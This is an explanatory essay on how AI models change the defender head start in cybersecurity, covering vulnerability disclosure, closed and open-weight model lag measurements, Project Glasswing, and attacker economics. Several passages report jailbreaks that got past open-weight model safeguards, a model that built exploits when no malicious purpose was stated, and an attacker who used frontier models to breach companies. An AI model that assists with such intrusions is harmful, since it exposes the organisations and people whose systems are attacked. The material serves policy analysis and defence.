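# Sufficient rather than frontier AI capability and the end of the defender head start in cybersecurity

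## Vulnerabilities, patches and the early release of AI models to defenders

In cybersecurity, a defender head start is a period in which defenders of computer systems can use a capability that attackers cannot yet use. In 2026 some AI developers tried to create one. Their strongest models had become good at finding weaknesses in software and writing code to attack them, so the developers gave those models to selected companies and software maintainers first. The length of the head start matters because defenders need time to find the weaknesses, repair them and get the repairs onto millions of machines. Analysts usually measure it by how long freely downloadable AI models take to catch up with the restricted ones. Another view is that it ends sooner, once the downloadable models are good enough for the attacks that do the damage.

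### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker make a computer do something its owner never allowed. For example, PHP2Shell is a pair of vulnerabilities, made public in October 2026, that let an attacker take over a web server. They were in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites whose programming language can be identified. According to *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it* (Ward, 2026), they had been there since at least 2012.

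For most of that time PHP2Shell was apparently a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. Attackers prize zero-days because no fix exists, so even an organisation that installs every update on the day it comes out can be vulnerable to one.

Then a researcher working with a model from the AI developer OpenAI found the flaws. Someone who finds a flaw and wants it fixed normally reports it privately to the maintainers and waits before making it public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report published in May by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the customary deadlines. The finder goes public 90 days after discovering the flaw or, if a patch (a published fix) arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The wait gives users time to update before attackers learn the details.

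When a Claude model finds a possible flaw in open-source software, people at Anthropic or an outside security firm usually reproduce it, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and send the maintainers a detailed report. Maintainers then take about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw.

Flaws do not always stay secret until a patch is ready. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the first attempts to attack PHP servers came on 17 October, four days before the patches. PHP's maintainers presumably knew about the flaws by then, so the flaws no longer met the strict definition of a zero-day. People running PHP servers were no better off, because they still had no patch to install.

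The patches came out on 21 October, and PHP2Shell became an n-day, a vulnerability already disclosed or fixed in public but still present on unpatched systems. Mass attacks began shortly afterwards. The security company Qualys had counted 167 million PHP installations on its customers' systems, and Ward reports that about one in a thousand had the update twelve hours after disclosure. The US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to take offline any system they could not fix at once, and Finland took government websites down.

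The US cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to patch their internet-facing PHP installations first, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026). Internet-facing systems accept connections from the open internet, so an attacker anywhere can reach them without first getting into the organisation's internal network.

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users' systems. In open-source projects, some of that time may pass before users can install the fix, because the code is public and a fix can be visible before the release that contains it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, looked at 18 security fixes for the Firefox browser and found a median of 19 days between the public fix and the release.

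Linux is a worse case. On 5 October 2026, its developers fixed a flaw in the handling of network connections, and on 27 October Anthropic announced that a Claude model had written an attack that uses the flaw to seize control of some servers. Ward notes that on 2 November, four weeks after the fix, users of Ubuntu, a version of Linux popular on servers, were still waiting for it, so even the most diligent administrators had no official update to install.

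The rest of the gap is the time it takes to install patches. Microsoft's managed update service for Windows typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet and forces a restart only on day 11, which Xiao and colleagues consider quick. Organisations generally take far longer. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ratings firm Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws known to have been exploited.

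Publishing a fix also helps attackers, since anyone can compare the software before and after the fix to see what changed. Xiao and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". Finding the bug this way used to be slow, specialised work, which gave people who updated late some protection, though not always enough. In March 2017 the Apache Software Foundation patched a flaw in Struts, a tool that companies use to build websites. The credit bureau Equifax did not install the patch. Two months later attackers used the flaw to break in, and they eventually took the personal data of 147 million Americans.

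### From a flaw to a working attack

An attacker who knows that a flaw exists usually develops a proof of concept before a working attack. A proof of concept is an input that triggers the vulnerability, for example by crashing the program, without yet giving the attacker control. Xiao and colleagues count this among the hardest steps, because it requires finding the bug, understanding what triggers it and being able to trigger it on demand. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that proofs of concept for PHP2Shell were already circulating when the patches were released.

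An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to do something the attacker wants, such as reading files or running commands. Some vulnerabilities are never turned into exploits. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a program that much of the internet relies on to process video. The vulnerability can crash FFmpeg, but they believe it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

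Modern software also has layers of protection, and a single flaw often gets an attacker past only one of them. A web browser, for example, confines the code that a page runs, and the operating system underneath has its own defences. An attacker may therefore need an exploit chain, which is a series of vulnerabilities used in sequence, each to get past one layer. Carlini and colleagues report a case in which such a chain would let an attacker write to the core of a person's operating system if that person merely visited a web page.

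Other targets can be compromised in one step. The same researchers describe a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, another operating system, that by itself gave complete control of the machine to someone with no account on it. "Hacking" therefore covers tasks of very different difficulty. Even with a finished exploit, an attacker running a campaign still has to find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection.

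### Closed and open-weight models

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only through a service the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model privately and modify it. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, are usually closed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the leading models on hacking tasks have consistently been closed.

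The arrangement lets the developer of a closed model monitor what users ask for, block dangerous requests with automatic filters, ban abusive customers and repair a safeguard when somebody finds a way round it. The developer can also withdraw the model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Hundreds of millions of people lost access to a model as a result. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake, and the government relaxed it within about three weeks.

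Nobody can do that to an open-weight model. Once the weights are released, people can copy them, share them and run them on private machines that no developer monitors. Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI points out that users with the weights can often reverse such training easily, and safeguards hardly impeded its own tests of recent open-weight models. Openness also has advantages that a security team may want as much as an attacker does. An organisation can run the model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to a particular task and rely on it not to change or disappear.

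A developer's control over a closed model is imperfect because users sometimes find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting the model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible at present for any provider. With Fable 5, it aimed to make jailbreaks narrow in scope or difficult to develop, and it kept customer data for 30 days so that it could investigate them. These measures work only if the developer can see how its model is being used and can change it.

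### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Releasing a model to defenders first depends on the developer controlling who can use it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic said it had no plans to make the model generally available, and a main reason was the model's ability to build exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers worried most that the model could both turn flaws into the components of an attack and combine those components into a complete one.

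Anthropic instead gave access through a programme described in its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The eleven outside launch partners were the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model so that they could scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The choice of partners follows from how patches work. When Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, millions of users can remove it from their own systems, but each of them has to install the update.

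Carlini and colleagues wrote that the delay was meant to let defenders start securing the most important systems "before models with similar capabilities become broadly available". They expect powerful models to favour defenders in the long run, as earlier automated bug-finding tools did, because developers will be able to catch flaws before they ship code. They see the danger in the transition, when old flaws are found faster than people can fix them.

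They also had reason to expect the delay to be short. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to hack. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, which every other developer is also pursuing. By June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had predicted that many other AI companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

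Anthropic meanwhile widened access, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June, including power, water and healthcare operators. That month it also released Fable 5, which Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) describes as having the same underlying capabilities as Mythos with more guardrails. In August Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product that returns findings and suggested patches without giving them direct use of the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), which announced that change, said Glasswing had given defenders "a window of time". In October the company moved Glasswing's members into a verification programme with three levels of access for security professionals. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026)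 describes a related effort that pairs the company's most cyber-capable models with human experts to help open-source maintainers find and patch flaws.

Anthropic sells the model, and outsiders have questioned its account. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play". His more substantial complaint, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, is that a security company, Aisle, had replicated the vulnerability findings with older, cheaper, public models. Schneier adds that finding a flaw in order to fix it is easier for an AI than finding and exploiting it, which favours defenders for now.

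The research group Epoch AI reached a compatible view in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. It found that Mythos Preview is a clear advance in developing exploits, but that its practical advantage in discovering flaws is uncertain, partly because Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on the search. If that is right, Anthropic held back a real advance, but much of what defenders did with the model may have been possible without it. Attackers with modest aims may also be able to do much of what they want without it.

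Anthropic and AISI both treat the head start as ending when something like the restricted model becomes available without its safeguards. AISI calls this head start "preparation time" and estimates it from the lag between closed and open-weight models, most recently 4 to 7 months. But an attacker who uses an n-day, a flaw that is already publicly known, to enter an unpatched web server has no flaw to discover and perhaps no exploit chain to build. Taking over a fully updated computer through its browser may require several new flaws that work together. If a weaker open-weight model is enough for the web server attack, defenders have already lost their lead on that attack, however far ahead the best closed model is. The head start may therefore end before open-weight models equal the restricted model, when they become good enough for the attacks that people actually carry out.

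## Matching the frontier versus being good enough

### How evaluators measure the lag

Evaluators measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by giving both the same hacking tests and finding the closed model whose results are closest to the open model's. The lag is usually the time between the two models' release dates. AISI published its first such comparison in July 2026. The best open-weight model it had tested by then was GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June.

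AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw or attacking a website. It grades the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

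AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a multi-step intrusion. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

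AISI based its estimate of 4 to 7 months on these results. In internal tests, it had found 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives the ranges less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in the same month and used a statistical method from educational testing, item response theory. The method gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit the results if

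chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. Where one model succeeds half the time, a model 400 points weaker succeeds about once in eleven tries. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as similar to Opus 4.6's, which again makes the lag four months.

The method assumes a single number can describe a model's ability, which CAISI's scores suggest is only roughly true. One of its benchmarks, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs a page's code and measures how far the model gets towards a full exploit for each. Mythos Preview scored 57% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41%, but on a set of difficult hacking puzzles GPT-5.5 did at least as well, with 71% to Mythos Preview's 66%. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench and 39% on the puzzles,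 which is a little over a third of Mythos Preview's score on the first and about 60% on the second. A lag of four months is therefore an average over skills on which the model may be much closer to the frontier or much further from it.

In October Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the underlying scores, on an index that combines results from many cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) at 157 and GPT-5.5 (April) at 162. Mythos Preview, also from April, scores 165, and the best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

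Epoch AI and AISI appear to have counted the lag differently, so the difference between Epoch AI's figure and AISI's 4 to 7 months may not mean that open-weight models have stopped catching up. Epoch AI's figure fits the dates only if it is counted back from October, when the comparison was published. AISI counts from the release of the weights, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Counted from that date, the lag is about four to six months.

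A model's lag in hacking can also differ from its lag in general ability. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was six months behind in general ability but four in hacking. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 32% overall, against an average of 76% for the top US models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

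### What a lag figure leaves out

Lag measures how far one model is behind another, so defenders cannot use it to determine what either model could do to a real system. Two models released four months apart might both be able to break into a hospital's network, or neither might.

The comparison also uses a version of the closed model that most attackers cannot get. CAISI switched off the developers' filters when it measured the abilities of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. That is the right way to measure capability, but a criminal has to deal with the filters. A closed model that is several months ahead may therefore still be less useful to a criminal than an open-weight one.

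At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on AISI's range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so someone using V4-Pro could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus. More attempts help if the model failed by bad luck, but not if it cannot do the task at all, and V4-Pro did worse on the range than even Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not itself at the frontier.

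What a model can do also depends heavily on its harness, the set of tools, prompts and software around it that lets it act as an agent. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the security company Aisle had found six and Mythos Preview one. This comparison didn't control for how hard each side looked. But if a good harness can make up for a weaker model, lag measured with one standard harness will overstate how long attackers have to wait.

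Other omissions make open-weight models look more dangerous than they are. AISI's ranges have no security staff trying to stop the intrusion, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that reaches step 11 on these ranges might make no progress on a well-run company's network.

### The argument from sufficiency

The blogger bulutmf responded to the launch of Mythos Preview with *Mythos and the shrinking patch window* (2026), an early argument that the "danger threshold" is "sufficiency" rather than parity. Parity is the point at which an open-weight model equals a given frontier model. A weaker model could do serious harm if it could find flaws in common targets, adapt known exploits to new systems, combine moderate flaws into a working attack and help people with average skills.

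Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, reached a similar view in June. He argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that "straightforward, workaday hacking does not require frontier models anymore".

The argument has four premises:

1. Many attack classes need less than frontier capability. An attack class is a kind of attack with its own requirements, such as exploiting a published flaw in an unpatched server.
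2. Open-weight models reach the level that those attacks need before they reach parity.
3. Nobody can enforce safeguards on an open-weight model.
4. Attackers will use whatever model is good enough.

If all four are true, defenders lose their head start on one attack class after another. By the time an open-weight model matches the restricted one, they have lost it on every attack the restricted model could carry out.

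Uren's evidence that attackers don't need frontier models comes from the security firm OALABS, which obtained the working files of a hacker who had used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to help him break into at least 14 companies. He was not very skilled, and he revealed his name by editing his CV on the machine he was attacking from. He often typed only vague instructions, and the model looked for weak points, wrote the exploit code and collected the data. Both models were at the frontier when they were released in late 2025, but newer models had overtaken them by June 2026.

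The case is good evidence of how much capability such attacks need, but weaker evidence about open-weight models, because the hacker used closed ones. Uren thinks the hacker could have done as well with Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own computers, but nobody tested this. Uren also accepts that attackers cannot just ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign. He thinks the models speed up the work of people who already know what they are doing.

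CyberScoop reports that XBOW, a company that uses AI to test its customers' security, looked at a wider range of models and found that GLM-5.2 and several closed models below the top rank performed strongly on many hacking tasks. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said the point was not even that such models were catching up with the frontier.

If an attack needs less capability than the frontier model offers, and open-weight models improve gradually, they will reach the level the attack needs before they match the frontier. Uren cites an evaluation that shows this happening. Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, released in late January 2026, was competitive on structured security tasks with closed models one to two months older, although it was worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

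But models do not always improve gradually. Cornelißen reports Z.ai's own figures, which show its ExploitBench score rising from 24 with GLM-5.2 to 54 with GLM-5.3 about ten weeks later. A jump of that size can carry a model past several thresholds at once and most of the way to parity. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) treated GLM-5.3 as having reached parity, writing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similarly capable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Epoch AI's index still had GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, so people can disagree about the date of parity as well.

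The evidence on safeguards is more one-sided. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, even with a known jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit and did not mention a malicious purpose. The nonprofit SaferAI had a similar result with offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. All these testers used the models as released, and CAISI notes that people who run a model privately can get around its safeguards.

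A developer can instead make the model worse at hacking before releasing it. Moonshot announced in October that it had done this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Downloading the weights does not restore the lost ability, though someone with enough expertise and computing power might train it back in. If the method works and other developers adopt it, open-weight models could keep improving at ordinary work while their hacking ability grows more slowly.

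Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, suggests as a rule of thumb that attackers do no extra work unless forced to. That supports the idea that they will settle for a model that is good enough. It also means that many will not bother with a new model while their old methods still work.

Uren's argument shows that restricting Mythos does nothing about attacks for which open-weight models are already good enough. But the restriction still delays attacks that need a more capable model, so the premises don't support Uren's conclusion that the debate over it is moot and that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

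### A separate head start for each kind of attack

A short formula makes the argument more exact. Let Sₖ be the sufficiency threshold of attack class k, meaning the lowest model capability at which that attack becomes practical for a given kind of attacker. Let O(t) be the capability of the best open-weight model t months after the developer gives its restricted model to defenders. The head start on class k, Hₖ, lasts until O(t) reaches Sₖ. If open-weight models begin at O(0) and gain g points a month, then

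Hₖ = (Sₖ − O(0)) / g, or zero if O(0) is already at or above Sₖ.

Suppose the restricted model has a capability of 100 on some invented scale. The best open-weight model has 70 and gains 5 points a month. Four attack classes with different thresholds give four different head starts:

| Threshold of the attack class | Points the open-weight model still needs | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 months |
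| 85 | 15 | 3 months |
| 100 | 30 | 6 months |
| 110 | 40 | 8 months |

An analyst who looked only at parity would estimate the head start at six months. That is correct for the attack that needs everything the restricted model has, but for the attack at 85 the head start is only three months. Defenders had no head start against the attack at 60, because criminals could already run a good enough model on the day defenders received the better one.

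Even the restricted model cannot carry out the attack at 110. Defenders have eight months before an open-weight model can, but for at least the first part of that time they have no model that could show them how the attack would work.

The example's least realistic assumption is steady progress. If the open-weight model instead stayed at 70 for five months and then jumped to 100, the head starts on the attacks at 85 and 100 would end on the same day, and it would hardly matter whether analysts had been tracking sufficiency or parity. The attack at 60 would be unaffected. The distinction matters most for attacks like this one, which open-weight models could already carry out when the head start began.

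### Why a threshold moves

Whether AI is good enough for an attacker depends on money as well as skill, since most attackers want to make a profit. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) starts from a simple model in which an attacker earns the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. That cost does not fall in proportion to the number of users, so criminals have favoured widely used software and methods that work on almost any victim, such as encrypting people's files and demanding payment to restore them (ransomware).

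For an attacker who relies on an AI model, the same idea gives a condition for when an attack pays:

c/p + m < N × q × v

Here c is the cost of one attempt by the model to build a working exploit, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so a working exploit costs c/p. The rest of the campaign costs m, which covers finding targets, renting servers and collecting the money. N is the number of unpatched targets, q is the share that the attacker compromises, and v is the value of each one.

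Suppose each attempt to build an exploit costs $1,000 and works half the time, and the campaign that uses the exploit costs another $3,000. The attacker spends $5,000 on average. If the campaign compromises 1% of unpatched machines and each compromised machine is worth $100, the attacker makes a $5,000 profit when 10,000 machines are unpatched and loses $1,000 when only 4,000 are. These numbers are invented, but the cost of the exploit is realistic. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working Firefox exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

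Solving the inequality for p gives the success rate that a model must have before the attack is worth running:

p > c / (N × q × v − m)

With 10,000 unpatched machines, a model that succeeds one time in seven is good enough. If defenders patch 4,000 of those machines, the model has to succeed more than one time in three. If they patch 6,000, it would have to succeed more than 100% of the time, so no model is good enough at these prices. Patching raises the required success rate by leaving less to steal, even though the model itself is unchanged.

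Attackers can lower it again. If a cheaper model cuts the cost of an attempt from $1,000 to $100, the whole campaign costs $3,200 and is profitable even with only 4,000 unpatched machines. The other costs can fall too. Saxe also argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who used closed models risked being exposed by the developer, and that GLM-5.2 has removed this risk.

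The threshold also differs between attackers. A single target worth $1 million, with a 1% chance of success, has the same expected value as the 10,000 machines worth $100 each. A weak model may therefore be worth using for a gang that can extort a large company, but not for someone who steals from home computers. A government that wants secrets may not care about profit.

### What stronger models still add

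One possible objection is that an attacker with a better model is still better off. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, warns that future AI systems could run entire attacks without human involvement, at a speed and on a scale that people could not match. An open-weight model that helps a person through one intrusion at a time is far less capable than that.

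Once an attack is profitable, a stronger model adds to the attacker's profit mostly by increasing the number of attacks. In the economic formula's example with 10,000 unpatched machines, the attacker makes a profit of $5,000. A stronger model that never fails would save only $1,000 on the exploit, while one that could run ten such campaigns at once, each against new targets, would add $45,000.

*Offense at Scale*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes a related effect. A company with 50 employees rarely faces an expert intruder, even if its defences are poor, because experts are scarce and have richer targets. Irregular calls this attacker scarcity and thinks many organisations depend on it without realising. In Irregular's view, this scarcity would start to disappear as models made consistent progress on the steps that used to require an expert, well before AI could run a whole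 attack unaided.

So the objection is right, and it limits the claim. When an open-weight model becomes good enough for an attack, defenders are no longer the only ones with that capability, but they may still have a better model that they can use to find and fix flaws faster than attackers find them. That advantage is limited because defenders have more to protect. *Tipping the Scales* points out that if the best models stay expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford to use them on all their systems, while an attacker needs to pay to examine only one promising part.

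### What would count as crossing a threshold

A more basic problem is that the "good enough" argument can fit almost any outcome. If attacks increase, its supporters can say that open-weight models have crossed the threshold, and if attacks don't increase, they can say that the threshold is a little higher or that criminals are slow to change.

The other side of the debate has had the same difficulty. In early October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month by then, and little seemed to have changed. Lambert said that those who warned about open-weight models had made a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm and looked set to be wrong.

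PHP2Shell and a run of other serious flaws followed. At the end of the month Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by the argument but admitted that it should have been more specific about what "fine" meant. Lambert saw a news report that emergency response teams were overstretched as "the system working", but someone who had predicted disaster could cite the same report. Neither reading has much to do with open-weight models in the case of PHP2Shell, because an OpenAI model helped find those flaws.

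To be testable, a claim that an open-weight model has crossed a threshold needs to specify five things:

- The attack class. A model may be good enough to exploit a published flaw and hopeless at finding a new one.
- The skill of the person using it. An expert can rescue a model that gets stuck, and a beginner cannot.
- The budget. A model that succeeds after $100,000 of attempts is good enough for a government and useless to a small-time thief.
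- A real target. The software should be a version that organisations actually run, with its usual protections switched on.
- The success rate. One success in a thousand attempts may be plenty against a million home routers, but not against a single bank.

Here is an invented example of such a claim. Within a week of a security fix becoming public for a named brand of web server, at least half of people with one to three years' experience in security, each spending no more than $5,000 on an open-weight model, can build an exploit that takes over the server in its normal configuration. Researchers could test this on their own machines and might find it false.

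AISI's range results meet part of this standard. They cover a defined kind of attack at a known cost, $46 a run for GLM-5.2, and include how many of the 32 steps the model completed. But the network was a simulation with nobody defending it. The model also worked alone, so the results don't show how far a person of a given skill would have got with its help. AISI's grades for its short tasks don't show this either, because they describe the experience someone would need without a model.

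A crossing defined this way concerns only a model's capability. Lambert's test combined capability with whether attackers use the model, so if no harm appears, the model may not be good enough, attackers may not have wanted it, or defenders may have patched in time.

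## What attackers have needed in past intrusions

Investigators' records of real break-ins are one way to test the claim that many types of attack need less than frontier capability. The latest records mostly cover 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview or Z.ai released GLM-5.2. If intruders succeeded that year with simple methods, a model might not need to do much to help them.

### How intruders got in

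Verizon, the US telecoms company, compiles an annual study of data breaches from its own cases and those of law enforcement and other firms. The latest edition covers incidents between November 2024 and October 2025 (Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026)). Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began when an attacker exploited a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier (Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*). Stolen credentials, such as usernames and passwords, had been the most common starting point in every previous edition. Passwork reports that the share of breaches that began with them fell from 22% to 13%, although attackers used credentials at some point in 39% of breaches.

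Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found almost the same share in its own 2025 investigations. Of the cases in which investigators could identify the first step, 32% began with an exploit (*M-Trends 2026*, 2026). The mix of first steps depends heavily on the kind of intrusion. A dash in the table means Mandiant gives no separate figure.

| First step | All investigations | Ransomware | Cloud systems |
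|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 32% | 27% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | – | 23% |
| Access from an earlier intruder | 10% | 30% | – |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Email phishing | 6% | – | 15% |
| Guessing passwords by brute force | – | 20% | – |

In voice phishing, the attacker phones a target, such as a company's help desk, and pretends to be an employee who needs a new password. Voice phishing has grown, while email phishing, which accounted for 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022, has since declined.

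About two-thirds of these intrusions therefore began without an exploit, and a model's score on exploit-building tests is a poor guide to whether it would help with those. An attacker who phones a help desk needs a convincing story, and one who has bought a password only needs to log in. Many ransomware gangs get their access from another group, which gets into a large number of organisations, often through malicious advertisements or compromised websites, and then sells or passes on the access. Mandiant has seen this hand-off happen in under 30 seconds.

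### Zero-days and old flaws

When an intrusion did begin with an exploit, the sufficiency argument depends largely on whether the attacker needed a zero-day. Researchers find many zero-days among exploited flaws. Mandiant examined 138 flaws that were disclosed in 2023 and exploited by attackers. Attackers first exploited 97 of them before the patch and 41 after it (matthewnichols, 2024, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*).

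Mandiant also tracks the average time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw it fixes. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, the first attack came before the patch. But the average can be negative even if most first attacks come after the patch. If attackers first exploit three flaws 10, 20 and 37 days after their patches, and a fourth 95 days before its patch, the average is −7 days.

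Counts of flaws also don't measure how many break-ins each flaw led to. A zero-day that a spy agency uses on five targets and an n-day that criminals use on 50,000 websites each count as one flaw. Verizon's 31% and Mandiant's 32% are based on break-ins, but they combine zero-days and n-days.

Attackers can also exploit the same flaw both before and after a patch is released. The three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often in its 2025 investigations, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, all began as zero-days. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before the patch came out in April, and Google tracked six more that used it afterwards. The later groups could start from public information, while the earlier ones had to find the flaw themselves or get it from someone who had.

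VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the age of 495 flaws that the company, which tracks exploitation, first recorded as exploited between January and June 2026. For each one, VulnCheck compared the earliest evidence of an attack with the date the flaw entered CVE, the standard public list of vulnerabilities:

- 23% were under attack on or before the day of publication
- 15% followed within the next month
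- 32% followed later in the first year
- 30% were more than a year old, including 11% that were more than four years old

The median was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. These figures probably understate how much attackers rely on old flaws, because each flaw enters the count only once. A flaw that criminals began using in 2021 and still use every day does not appear in the 2026 figures.

IAPS's policy briefing *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) gives a much more alarming series. It puts the average time from disclosure to exploitation at 2.3 years in 2018, 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. If the series groups flaws by when they were disclosed, much of this fall is an illusion, because the averages for recent flaws can include only those exploited quickly. A flaw disclosed in April 2026 and exploited a year later could not yet have been counted.

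CISA's official catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities omits many that attackers use. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable machines as bait and saw attackers exploit 61 of the 495 flaws on them. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

### The race between exploits and patches

In at least some famous cases, N-day attacks used to leave more time to patch. The WannaCry ransomware spread around the world on 12 May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw it used. Its makers had help from an exploit for the flaw that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published four weeks before the attack. Mass attacks using Citrix Bleed, a flaw in equipment that companies use for remote access, began about two weeks after the patch of October 2023, although a few attackers had been using the flaw since August.

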